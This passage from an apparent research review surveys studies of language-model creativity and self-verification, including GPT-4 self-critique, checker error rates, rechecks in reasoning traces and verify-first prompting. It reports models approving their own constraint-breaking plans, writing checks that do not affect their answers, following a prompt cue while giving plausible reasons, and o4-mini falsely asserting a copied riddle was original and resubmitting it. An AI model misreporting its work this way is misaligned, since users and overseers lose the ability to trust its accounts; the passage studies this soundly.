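In *denial prompting*, GPT-4o lists the ideas in each answer, and the next prompt forbids the model to reuse them. Both this method and a plain request for novelty lowered the quality of the MacGyver answers without making them more original. On stories, denial prompting raised originality from 0.68 to 0.73 but lowered quality from 0.85 to 0.74. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, steadily increased originality. A score that combined originality with quality rose at first, then fell as quality declined.

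The rest of the table suggests that quality and originality don't have to conflict. The larger model and the one with further training scored higher on quality and at least as high on originality. The reference solutions, which people had written or approved, beat every model on both. A weak model may have to sacrifice quality to produce something unusual, while a stronger solver can find an unusual answer that still works.

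This evidence has two weaknesses. The originality score measures wording, so a familiar idea in new words counts as original. The quality score combines broken constraints with every other kind of failure, so a lower score doesn't show whether the proposals broke more constraints.

Tan, Choy and colleagues came closer to measuring ideas in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026). At each step of a solution, they had the model write ten possible next steps and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. It is zero when all ten steps express one idea and rises as the model spreads its probability over more ideas. On 50 MacGyver problems, it agreed moderately well with people's judgements of which model had the broader range of ideas.

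Larger and newer models did not score consistently higher. Across several Llama and Vicuna models, the variety of ideas stayed about the same or fell, and Tan and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may be the reason. If so, a newer model might break fewer constraints partly because it proposes safer ideas. This explanation would fit the small drop in creativity that Qian and colleagues saw with their more careful prompt, but the OLMo results count against it.

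The design can't settle the question because Tan and colleagues judged feasibility only on the path the model considered most probable, not on the more unusual steps that made the entropy high. A better test would collect many proposals for the same problem and count how many stated constraints each one breaks, to see whether the most unusual ones break the most.

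## Can a model find the errors in its own proposals?

The models in Kruthof's experiment wrote their checklists as part of the plan, and in the cases Kruthof examined they never marked a broken constraint as broken. They might do better if checking were a separate task. For example, a user can start a new conversation, paste in the finished proposal and ask the model whether it is correct. This is called *self-verification* if the same model wrote the proposal.

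Many systems have a model write several answers and judge each one, then keep only the answers it approves. This helps only if the model is more likely to approve a valid answer than an invalid one.

### Is checking easier than generating?

The usual argument for self-verification is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, every dot in a network gets one of a few colours, and no two connected dots may share a colour. With three colours and 20 dots, there are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the network, and finding one that works can take a long search. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Many puzzles and scheduling problems are also easier to check than to solve.

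Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reply that the argument applies only to a checker that carries out the checking procedure. Checking a colouring is easy for someone who goes through the connections one by one, but that doesn't help a model that reaches its verdict by recalling similar text. They consider such recall, which they call "approximate retrieval", a better description of what language models do. That description may understate what current models can do, but their logical point doesn't depend on it.

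Another reason to expect checking to be easier doesn't assume any procedure. People can often recognise a name they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest something similar holds for language models, since a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas an answer requires getting a whole sequence right.

Speculative scenarios complicate the argument further because they leave gaps, whereas a colouring problem includes everything that matters. To show that a proposal is consistent with the premises, a checker has to find a possible situation in which the premises, the background facts and the proposal are all true. In elementary formal logic this is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of a hard problem. Showing that the proposal is sufficient is no easier, because the goal has to come about in every such situation. To see that the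 waiting plan for the keypad might fail, for example, a checker has to think of a kind of restart that leaves the lock on, which takes some of the same inventiveness as making proposals.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that an action called "succumb" requires a condition called "pain".

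In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 wrote a solution and then received a separate request to check it. If it approved the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise it received its criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, a program that always judged correctly checked the solutions instead and told GPT-4 only whether each one was right. In a third, the researchers asked the original question up to 15 times without feedback, stopping when the program accepted an answer.

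| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Feedback from a program | Repeated question, program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues describe a collapse in performance under self-critique, but only graph colouring clearly shows one. The drops were two problems out of 100 in the Game of 24 and four out of 100 in Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model solved 15 more problems with self-critique than with a single answer. The benefit of a reliable external check is much clearer, since it improved results on every task.

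Self-critique failed in graph colouring because GPT-4 was bad at judging colourings. Given 500 candidates, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, and only five of the 30 it accepted were correct. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, less than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting everything. In the self-critique loop, it usually rejected a correct answer when it had one, then produced worse ones until the rounds ran out. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph.

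Results from the Game of 24 give some support to the reply about procedures. When GPT-4 checked expressions that equaled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%. It therefore rejected some correct answers even after doing the arithmetic correctly.

### Measuring what a filter adds

Accuracy is evidently a poor measure of a checker. What matters to someone who uses the approved answers is how much better they are than the unfiltered ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the *generation-verification gap* and define it as

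gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The model f writes the answers and the model g checks them. In self-verification, they are the same model. J(f) is the average score of f's answers, which is the share that are correct when every answer is either right or wrong. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, which the function w turns into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the new distribution f[w(û_g)]. With a yes-or-no check, approved answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0, so the gap is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

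Suppose a model makes 100 proposals, of which 20 are valid, and then checks them. If it accepts 90% of the valid proposals and 40% of the invalid ones, it accepts 18 valid proposals and 32 invalid ones. The check raises the share of valid proposals from 20% to only 36% (18 of 50).

It is easy to hear "the checker recognises 90% of valid proposals" and conclude that 90% of its approvals are right. But there are four times as many invalid proposals as valid ones, so even a moderate rate of false acceptance lets through more invalid proposals than valid ones. In general, if v is the share of proposals that are valid, t the share of valid ones that the checker accepts, and e the share of invalid ones that it accepts, then the share of accepted proposals that are valid is

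vt / (vt + (1 − v)e)

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to predict how much accuracy would improve if models retried each problem until a checker approved an answer, up to ten times. The actual gains closely matched the predictions, and the match improved as the number of attempts rose.

### Where the gap vanishes

If t and e are equal, the formula gives v, so the check has achieved nothing. Song and colleagues looked for cases like this in models from 2023 and 2024 that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Some small models, such as Llama 2 7B, could solve some mathematics problems, but almost no method of checking improved their results.

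On trivia questions, filtering a model's answers by its own judgments barely changed accuracy at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned who wrote a song has no other way to check its guess.

Sudokus are easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from checking their solutions. On four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model, a rough measure of its size) gained almost nothing from filtering their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it kept after filtering were right. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in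 training but few checked sudokus. These results support the reply by Stechly and colleagues for the smaller models but count against it for the largest.

The gap also falls close to zero, for models of every size, after two or three rounds of training a model on the answers it approved. By then the models' answers had become less varied, and a large sample of answers to a question was less likely to include a correct one. One explanation the researchers offer is that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. That explanation is worrying for someone looking for inventive proposals, because the valid ones are likely to be rare correct answers.

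### Does it help to check three times?

Repeating the check and keeping only the proposals that pass every time can reduce a 40% rate of false acceptance, but only if the checks don't all make the same mistakes.

If three checks always give the same verdict, the second and third change nothing, and the share of accepted proposals that are valid stays at 36%. If the checks instead err independently, one check's mistake about a proposal doesn't change the chance that the others make it too. A valid proposal then passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, which leaves 14.6 of the 20 valid proposals on average. An invalid proposal passes all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, which leaves 5.1 of the 80. About 74% of the accepted proposals are then valid.

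Real checks probably fall in between. Suppose that 16 of the invalid proposals contain a mistake that every check misses, and that each check independently accepts a quarter of the other 64. A single check still accepts 32 invalid proposals, as before. The table shows the share of accepted proposals that are valid as the number of checks rises.

| Checks that must all approve | Identical checks | Some shared mistakes | Independent checks |
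|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 46% | 74% |
| 5 | 36% | 42% | 94% |
| 10 | 36% | 30% | 99.9% |

If the checks share some mistakes, ten checks are worse than one, because each further check rejects another tenth of the remaining valid proposals but never removes the 16 invalid ones that all the checks miss. A user who sees ten approvals will probably feel more confident than after one, even though the approved proposals are less likely to be valid.

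Song and colleagues combined three ways of asking a model for a verdict. One used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", another asked for reasoning followed by yes or no, and the third asked for reasoning followed by a score out of ten. With the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and requiring all three to approve gained 3.65 points. The combined gain is well short of the 7 points that the separate gains add up to, which suggests that the three methods share many of their mistakes.

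*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which a model answers questions without access to the solutions, judges its own answers and trains on the ones it approves. The model checks whether each answer leads back to the original question, whether its facts are right, and whether it is correct overall. It repeats each check up to five times and discards the answer after a single rejection.

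With eight answers per question and five repetitions, this raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and by 6.7 points on another contest. On programming problems, training on unfiltered answers made the model worse while training on approved answers improved it, so the approvals must have carried some information about which answers were good. But when the model wrote few answers per question, stricter checking could leave too few to train on. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had smaller and less consistent gains.

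### Why the author and the checker make the same mistakes

A false belief is the most obvious mistake that can affect both a model's proposal and its check of that proposal. For example, the false belief about radio waves could lead a model both to suggest the wooden panel and to approve it. Asking again in a new conversation won't remove a belief that comes from training.

The way models check makes this worse. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both authors and checkers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They noticed that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems the checker's own solution is often wrong, so it rejects a correct answer that disagrees with it. This kind of mistake appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections they analysed in the hard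 group. If the same model wrote the answer, the checker can instead repeat the original mistake, get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with checking by other models, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine problem sets ranging from sudoku to social science. The main comparison covered the 21 models that had received further training after pretraining. Models improved results least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from other models in the same family (such as Qwen3), and most when they checked answers from another family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

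Part of this difference may come from the strength of the authors rather than from shared mistakes. A strong model that checks its own work is checking a strong author, while the average author from another family is weaker and leaves more room for improvement. The results on similarity are harder to explain this way. Lu and colleagues measured how closely the text of two models' solutions matched, and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from authors that resembled them. They repeated the analysis using how predictable an author's text was to each checker, relative to other checkers of the same author. This removes differences in author strength, and false acceptance still rose with similarity.

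They attribute the small gains from self-verification to newer models having already checked their answers before being asked to. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases don't prove that a real check took place, but if one did, the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed once, and a second check is close to the case in the table's "identical" column.

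Using a different company's model as the checker reduces the number of shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about past stock market prices. Each model family was right more than 90% of the time, but the two models failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have by chance. Some questions are harder than others, so two checkers can make the same mistakes even if neither learned them from the other.

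### Better authors make errors that are harder to catch

Self-verification may not improve as models do. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models were more accurate checkers overall, but that the answers they wrote were also harder to check. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

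Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the whole solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues used another model to count surface-level errors in wrong solutions, and found fewer in those written by more capable models.

The earlier formula shows how little this check improves a strong author's proposals. Suppose the author makes 100 proposals and 60 are valid. The checker accepts 90% of the valid ones (54) and 83% of the invalid ones (about 33), so the share of valid proposals rises from 60% to only 62%. The strong author's proposals are still better than a weaker author's.

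Filtering answers can help a weaker model much more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B initially scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one helped little on the hardest problems, where both checkers did badly, or on the easiest, where both already recognised correct answers.

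These results also differ from the older ones in the main kind of mistake. GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring because it rejected its own correct answers. When stronger models wrote the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' tests, checkers recognised most correct answers, and their main mistake was accepting wrong ones. Wrong acceptances are the greater risk for someone who asks a model for inventive proposals, since an approved plan may be carried out, while a rejected one only leads to another attempt.

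### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

Davidson and colleagues found that models often verify facts better than they produce them, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding of almost no gap between the two abilities for trivia. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise the correct answer declined more slowly.

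GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, with little time to reason, it was right 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Given a correct and an incorrect score for the same game, it will therefore accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

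The two findings may differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers. If a model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, whatever led it to that answer will probably also lead it to accept the answer when it checks. That need not be true of a wrong answer from someone else. The models also differ in size and age, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it suggests that GPT 5.4's figures for checking other people's claims would overstate how well it checks its own.

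With more reasoning effort, the OpenAI models judged statements about as well overall, but they were more likely to accept both correct and incorrect ones.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when shown them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this with the weekly American music charts, where they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. This is only an analogy, because a scenario changes facts in the prompt rather than through training. But a model that makes proposals from the new premise may likewise approve proposals that depend on the old fact, and a test of its proposals alone would miss this.

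### Can training make a model a better judge of itself?

If models check badly because their training rewards only solving, rewarding checking might help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems for a thousand steps. One version was rewarded for correct solutions, and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. The batches it judged contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't do well by always approving.

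Training the smallest model to solve did not improve its judgement of its own answers, but training it to judge improved both that judgement and its solutions. The researchers also tested all three models on solutions by a different model. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
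| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't make a model a better checker. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model improved at checking almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. With only three models tested, it is hard to tell whether the advantage of learning to judge shrinks as models get larger.

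More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them (38.4% against 38.9% for the largest). The largest model's solutions were also about a quarter as long when it was trained to judge as when it was trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the smallest and largest models, and the largest solved 40.3% of problems.

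Better judgement helped the smallest model only modestly when it chose among 32 of its own answers. Compared with taking the most common answer, adding the model's verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two sets of problems and left a third unchanged. On the 2025 AIME, which has 30 questions, the score rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem solved. Before the training, adding the verdicts had lowered accuracy on one set from 14.3% to 10.7%.

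To reward correct judgements, Chen and colleagues used a program that compared each answer with a reference solution. The training therefore needs an external verifier, even though the finished model can judge answers without one. Lee and Liang's method trains without reference solutions, but they still used problems with known answers to choose which version of the model to keep.

### From problems with known answers to speculative scenarios

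Researchers chose mathematics, planning and trivia because someone can score the answers. In most speculative scenarios nobody can, so the three numbers in the acceptance formula are unknown. A user can count how many proposals a model approves but not how many of those approvals are wrong. The general reasons for shared mistakes should apply to scenarios too, since they concern what the model treats as true and how it checks, but the percentages shouldn't be expected to be the same.

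How well the findings carry over also depends on which part of a proposal the model is checking. Adding up a research plan's costs and comparing the total with the budget is similar to the mathematics in these experiments, and Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems. The model doesn't have to recall the budget, because it is in the prompt. But Kruthof's results show that models can still approve plans that break stated limits.

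Background facts are closer to trivia, where models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. About half of GPT-4's errors on the MacGyver problems involved such facts, for example proposing to use a tool for something it physically can't do. If the comparison holds, self-verification helps least with the most common errors in inventive proposals. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because people can often work out whether a tool will bend or fit, which they can't do with a lottery number. GPT-4 also gave fewer infeasible answers to the MacGyver problems when it reflected step by step.

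None of these experiments tests whether a model can notice that a description leaves the outcome open. A sudoku has no missing premises. In the keypad game, the right verdict on the waiting plan may be "it depends on the restart", which a checker can't give if it has to choose between "valid" and "invalid". Allowing a third answer would be easy, but accuracy on two-way verdicts doesn't measure how well a model would use it.

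A checker's approvals are also less reliable when proposals are inventive, because fewer of them are valid. If only 5 of 100 proposals are valid, the checker that accepts 90% of valid and 40% of invalid proposals will approve an average of 4.5 valid ones and 38 invalid ones, so only about 11% of its approvals will be right. A checker that compares each proposal with its own solution is likely to reject the most unusual valid ones, so it may accept far fewer than 90% of these.

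One way to estimate a checker's error rates is to plant mistakes in sound proposals and count how many it finds. *Finding Flawed Fictions* used this method with short stories. But the model didn't make the planted mistakes, and the evidence on similarity suggests that it will catch them more often than its own. The method therefore probably overestimates how well a model checks its own proposals, and measuring by how much would require some way to score those proposals.

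## Does the check a model writes down change its answer?

Models also check their work without a separate request. Remarks such as "let me check" are common in a *reasoning trace*, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. In the keypad game, a model might write that it has compared the waiting plan with all four premises and found no conflict. That comparison may have shaped the answer, or the model might have given the same answer without it.

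Researchers can test whether a written check changes the answer in three main ways. They can count how often a check reverses an earlier result, remove the check and see whether accuracy falls, or plant an error and see whether the model catches it. Versions of the last two go back to 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes another test, which replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

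### How often a recheck reverses a result

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, counted the checks that four open reasoning models wrote while solving contest mathematics. They split each reasoning trace into steps at line breaks, then used GPT-5 to pick out the steps in which a model explicitly monitored or revised its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the trace. GPT-5 then divided them into *rethinks*, which change the strategy, and *rechecks*, which test a result the model has already stated.

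A recheck counted as corrective only if the earlier result was wrong and the recheck led to a right one. About 85% to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory. A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the steps agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88.7% of them, and classed 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) as corrective. Models also reflected most on the easiest problem set, so difficulty doesn't seem to trigger reflection.

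However, GPT-5 was instructed to label a recheck "confirmatory" whether it confirmed a right result or reaffirmed a wrong one. The label therefore covers both false acceptance and what a good checker does when the work is sound. The share of confirmatory rechecks also depends on the sample. When Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older contest problems, roughly 30% had found or corrected an error.

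A recheck that confirms a correct answer may still be useful, because it might have caught an error if the answer had been wrong. Counting how often a model changes its answer after a recheck can't show whether the recheck would have caught that error.

### What happens when the rechecks stop

Long and colleagues also trained a small program to recognise the sentence that begins a recheck. Whenever it found one, they inserted a sentence saying the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, they looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in their collection and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

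| Model | No intervention | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks helped, but not much for their length. The small gains from selective suppression may be noise, since three of the five problem sets have 40 problems or fewer.

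Inserting the sentence isn't quite the same as deleting the rechecks, because the sentence presents the result as correct and could mislead a model that was about to find a mistake. Some models also started checking again despite the sentence, which would make the rechecks look less useful than they are.

### Planting an error

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contained it, for example the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with it, and the model continued from there. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

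blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's but only 28% of the time when the mistake is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message.

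Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the word doesn't name a mistake or a premise. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost the same as the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which is full of self-corrections, whereas the typical example in ordinary training data has none.

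In this test "Wait" always followed an error, so the results don't show how often it would make a model abandon a right answer. That is a real risk, since GPT-4 rejected its own correct graph colourings. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors that models had made themselves when these were presented as the user's, so planted errors are evidently much easier to catch than natural ones.

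*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model uses a correct check already in its trace. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in the preceding steps, left the check intact and asked for the final answer straight away. Some models followed the check and recovered the right answer, while others ignored it and answered from the altered numbers.

Their *True-Thinking Score* measures this for any step. Let y be the answer that the model gives after its full, unaltered reasoning. The score combines two differences in the probability of y:

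N = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½(|N| + |S|)

Suppose a recheck confirms sound work. Altering the recheck doesn't change the answer, because the earlier steps already settle it, so N is 0. But if the earlier steps contained errors, the intact recheck might raise the probability of y from 10% to 70%. S is then 0.6 and the score is 0.3. If we counted only how often altering the recheck reverses the answer, we would miss that it could have corrected a wrong one.

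Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. When a model had ignored a correct self-check and answered wrongly, the researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it take the check into account. At best, this recovered the right answer about 51% of the time. The scoring method works by altering numbers and focuses on mathematics, so these percentages may not apply to checking whether a plan fits a story.

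### Two checks that look alike

It is hard to tell from a check's wording whether it affects the model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the probability that the model would reach its final answer, which was correct. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

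To measure this, the researchers cut a trace after each step and had the model complete it 50 times from there. The share of completions that reach the original answer estimates how settled that answer is at that point. A step's *advantage* is the change in this share from just before the step to just after it. The researchers called a step consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps were consequential with its long reasoning mode off, and even fewer with it on.

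Other models tried to pick out the consequential steps by reading the traces. The best did better than chance, but its score was only about one-ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the measurements. Models the researchers trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but they still reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score on traces that ended in a right one.

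A further experiment shows that a model can write out relevant-looking reasons even when a cue in the prompt has effectively decided its answer. Qwen3-1.7B read 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people had judged the author to be in the wrong. Some prompts included a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The cue raised agreement with that view from 37% to 95% and reduced the share of responses containing at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

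A low advantage doesn't prove that a check has no effect on the answer, though. If a model would make the same comparison with the premises in nearly every completion, writing it down barely changes the probability of the answer, even if the answer depends on that comparison. Du and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a routine, reliable check could have almost no measured advantage.

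### Breaking the same rule again

A mathematics problem has a right answer, whereas a request for inventive solutions has many, all of which must follow certain rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models on a task of this kind, in which they had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

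A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and fairly simple mathematics, and it couldn't come from the existing test. Models invented the questions in one version of the task and looked for existing trick questions in the other. Three models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model was then told which questions had failed, explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

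As a rough benchmark, the last column of this table shows what the pass rate would be if each failed question got a second try with the same chance of success as the first.

| Task | First attempt | After reflection | A second try at the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Finding questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |

When models invented questions, reflection did no better than this benchmark. The benchmark is slightly generous, because failures probably cluster in the harder sessions, but there is little sign that the written critiques helped. The improvement was larger when models had to find questions, perhaps because knowing which questions had failed narrowed the search. Asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, recovered roughly one more question.

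Of the 567 revised questions that failed again, 85.4% failed for the same kind of reason as before. Many repeats would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure accounted for most of the total. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failures within each task and method, 74.7% still matched. The models therefore repeated the same kind of failure about 11 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

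In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was widely shared and wasn't part of the test, but it is one of the test's original questions. After this failed, o4-mini defended its choice and submitted the same riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original questions when asked. The models in Kruthof's experiment could restate constraints that their plans broke, and o4-mini could similarly mention the rule against using original questions without applying it properly.

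Models marketed for reasoning showed no advantage here, although reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's test. A model can catch a wrong sum by recalculating it, but to check originality it must recall the right list and compare the question with it. These results depend on the judges, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two human raters agreed with each other about equally well before discussing their differences.

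### Checking an answer before writing one

The best evidence that written checks can improve answers comes from asking models to check first. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models a problem with a possible answer and told them to verify that answer before solving the problem. The possible answer was usually arbitrary, and for mathematics it was always "1".

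In the bat-and-ball problem, the model supposes that the ball costs $1. The bat must then cost $2, which makes the total $3 instead of $1.10. To find this conflict, the model has to write out both that the two items cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People who answer "10 cents" overlook the second condition.

Wu and Yao's theory treats a problem as a set of constraints and rests on three assumptions:

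- *Limited capacity:* a model that starts solving at once attends to only some of the constraints.
- *Verification asymmetry:* checking an answer is easier for a model than producing one, and checking a wrong answer brings out a constraint that it violates.
- *Contextual adherence:* once the model has written a constraint down, the rest of its answer respects it.

Let S\* be the set of correct answers, S_CoT the set of answers a model might give with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and S_VF the set it might give when it verifies first. The check adds a constraint that the model would otherwise have missed. This rules out some wrong answers but no correct ones, so S\* ⊆ S_VF ⊆ S_CoT. Wu and Yao conclude that a correct answer is at least as likely when the model verifies first as when it reasons in the ordinary way.

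That conclusion holds only if the check doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and the check rules out half of its wrong answers. If those odds stay the same, the chance of a right answer rises to 40/70, or 57%. But if reading a bad answer makes the model more likely to make a similar mistake, the chance could fall even though fewer answers remain.

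The second assumption is also doubtful in general, as the research on separate verification requests shows. Wu and Yao defend it partly on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are harder to solve than to check) and that models are aligned with most people. But a model can share that belief without being good at checking solutions.

The measured gains are more persuasive than the theory. The table gives accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting, then with verification first.

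| Model | School word problems | Harder mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6% → 74.5% | 47.4% → 56.2% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 94.9% on the science questions with this method and made about 30% fewer errors than without it. There are only 198 questions, so that is a difference of about four errors.

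Changing the suggested answer from "1" to "2025" made little difference, so the benefit probably comes from writing out the conditions rather than from the verdict on the suggested answer. But the models in the table also wrote roughly 20% to 50% more text when they verified first, so the comparison with ordinary prompting can't separate the effect of checking from that of reasoning for longer.

A test on programming problems partly addresses this, because it gave each method two requests. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% of one set of problems on the first attempt. It solved 85.9% when it was given its earlier reasoning and answer to refine, and 90.2% when it was given only the answer to verify before solving the problem again from scratch. The earlier reasoning may have caused it to repeat its mistakes.

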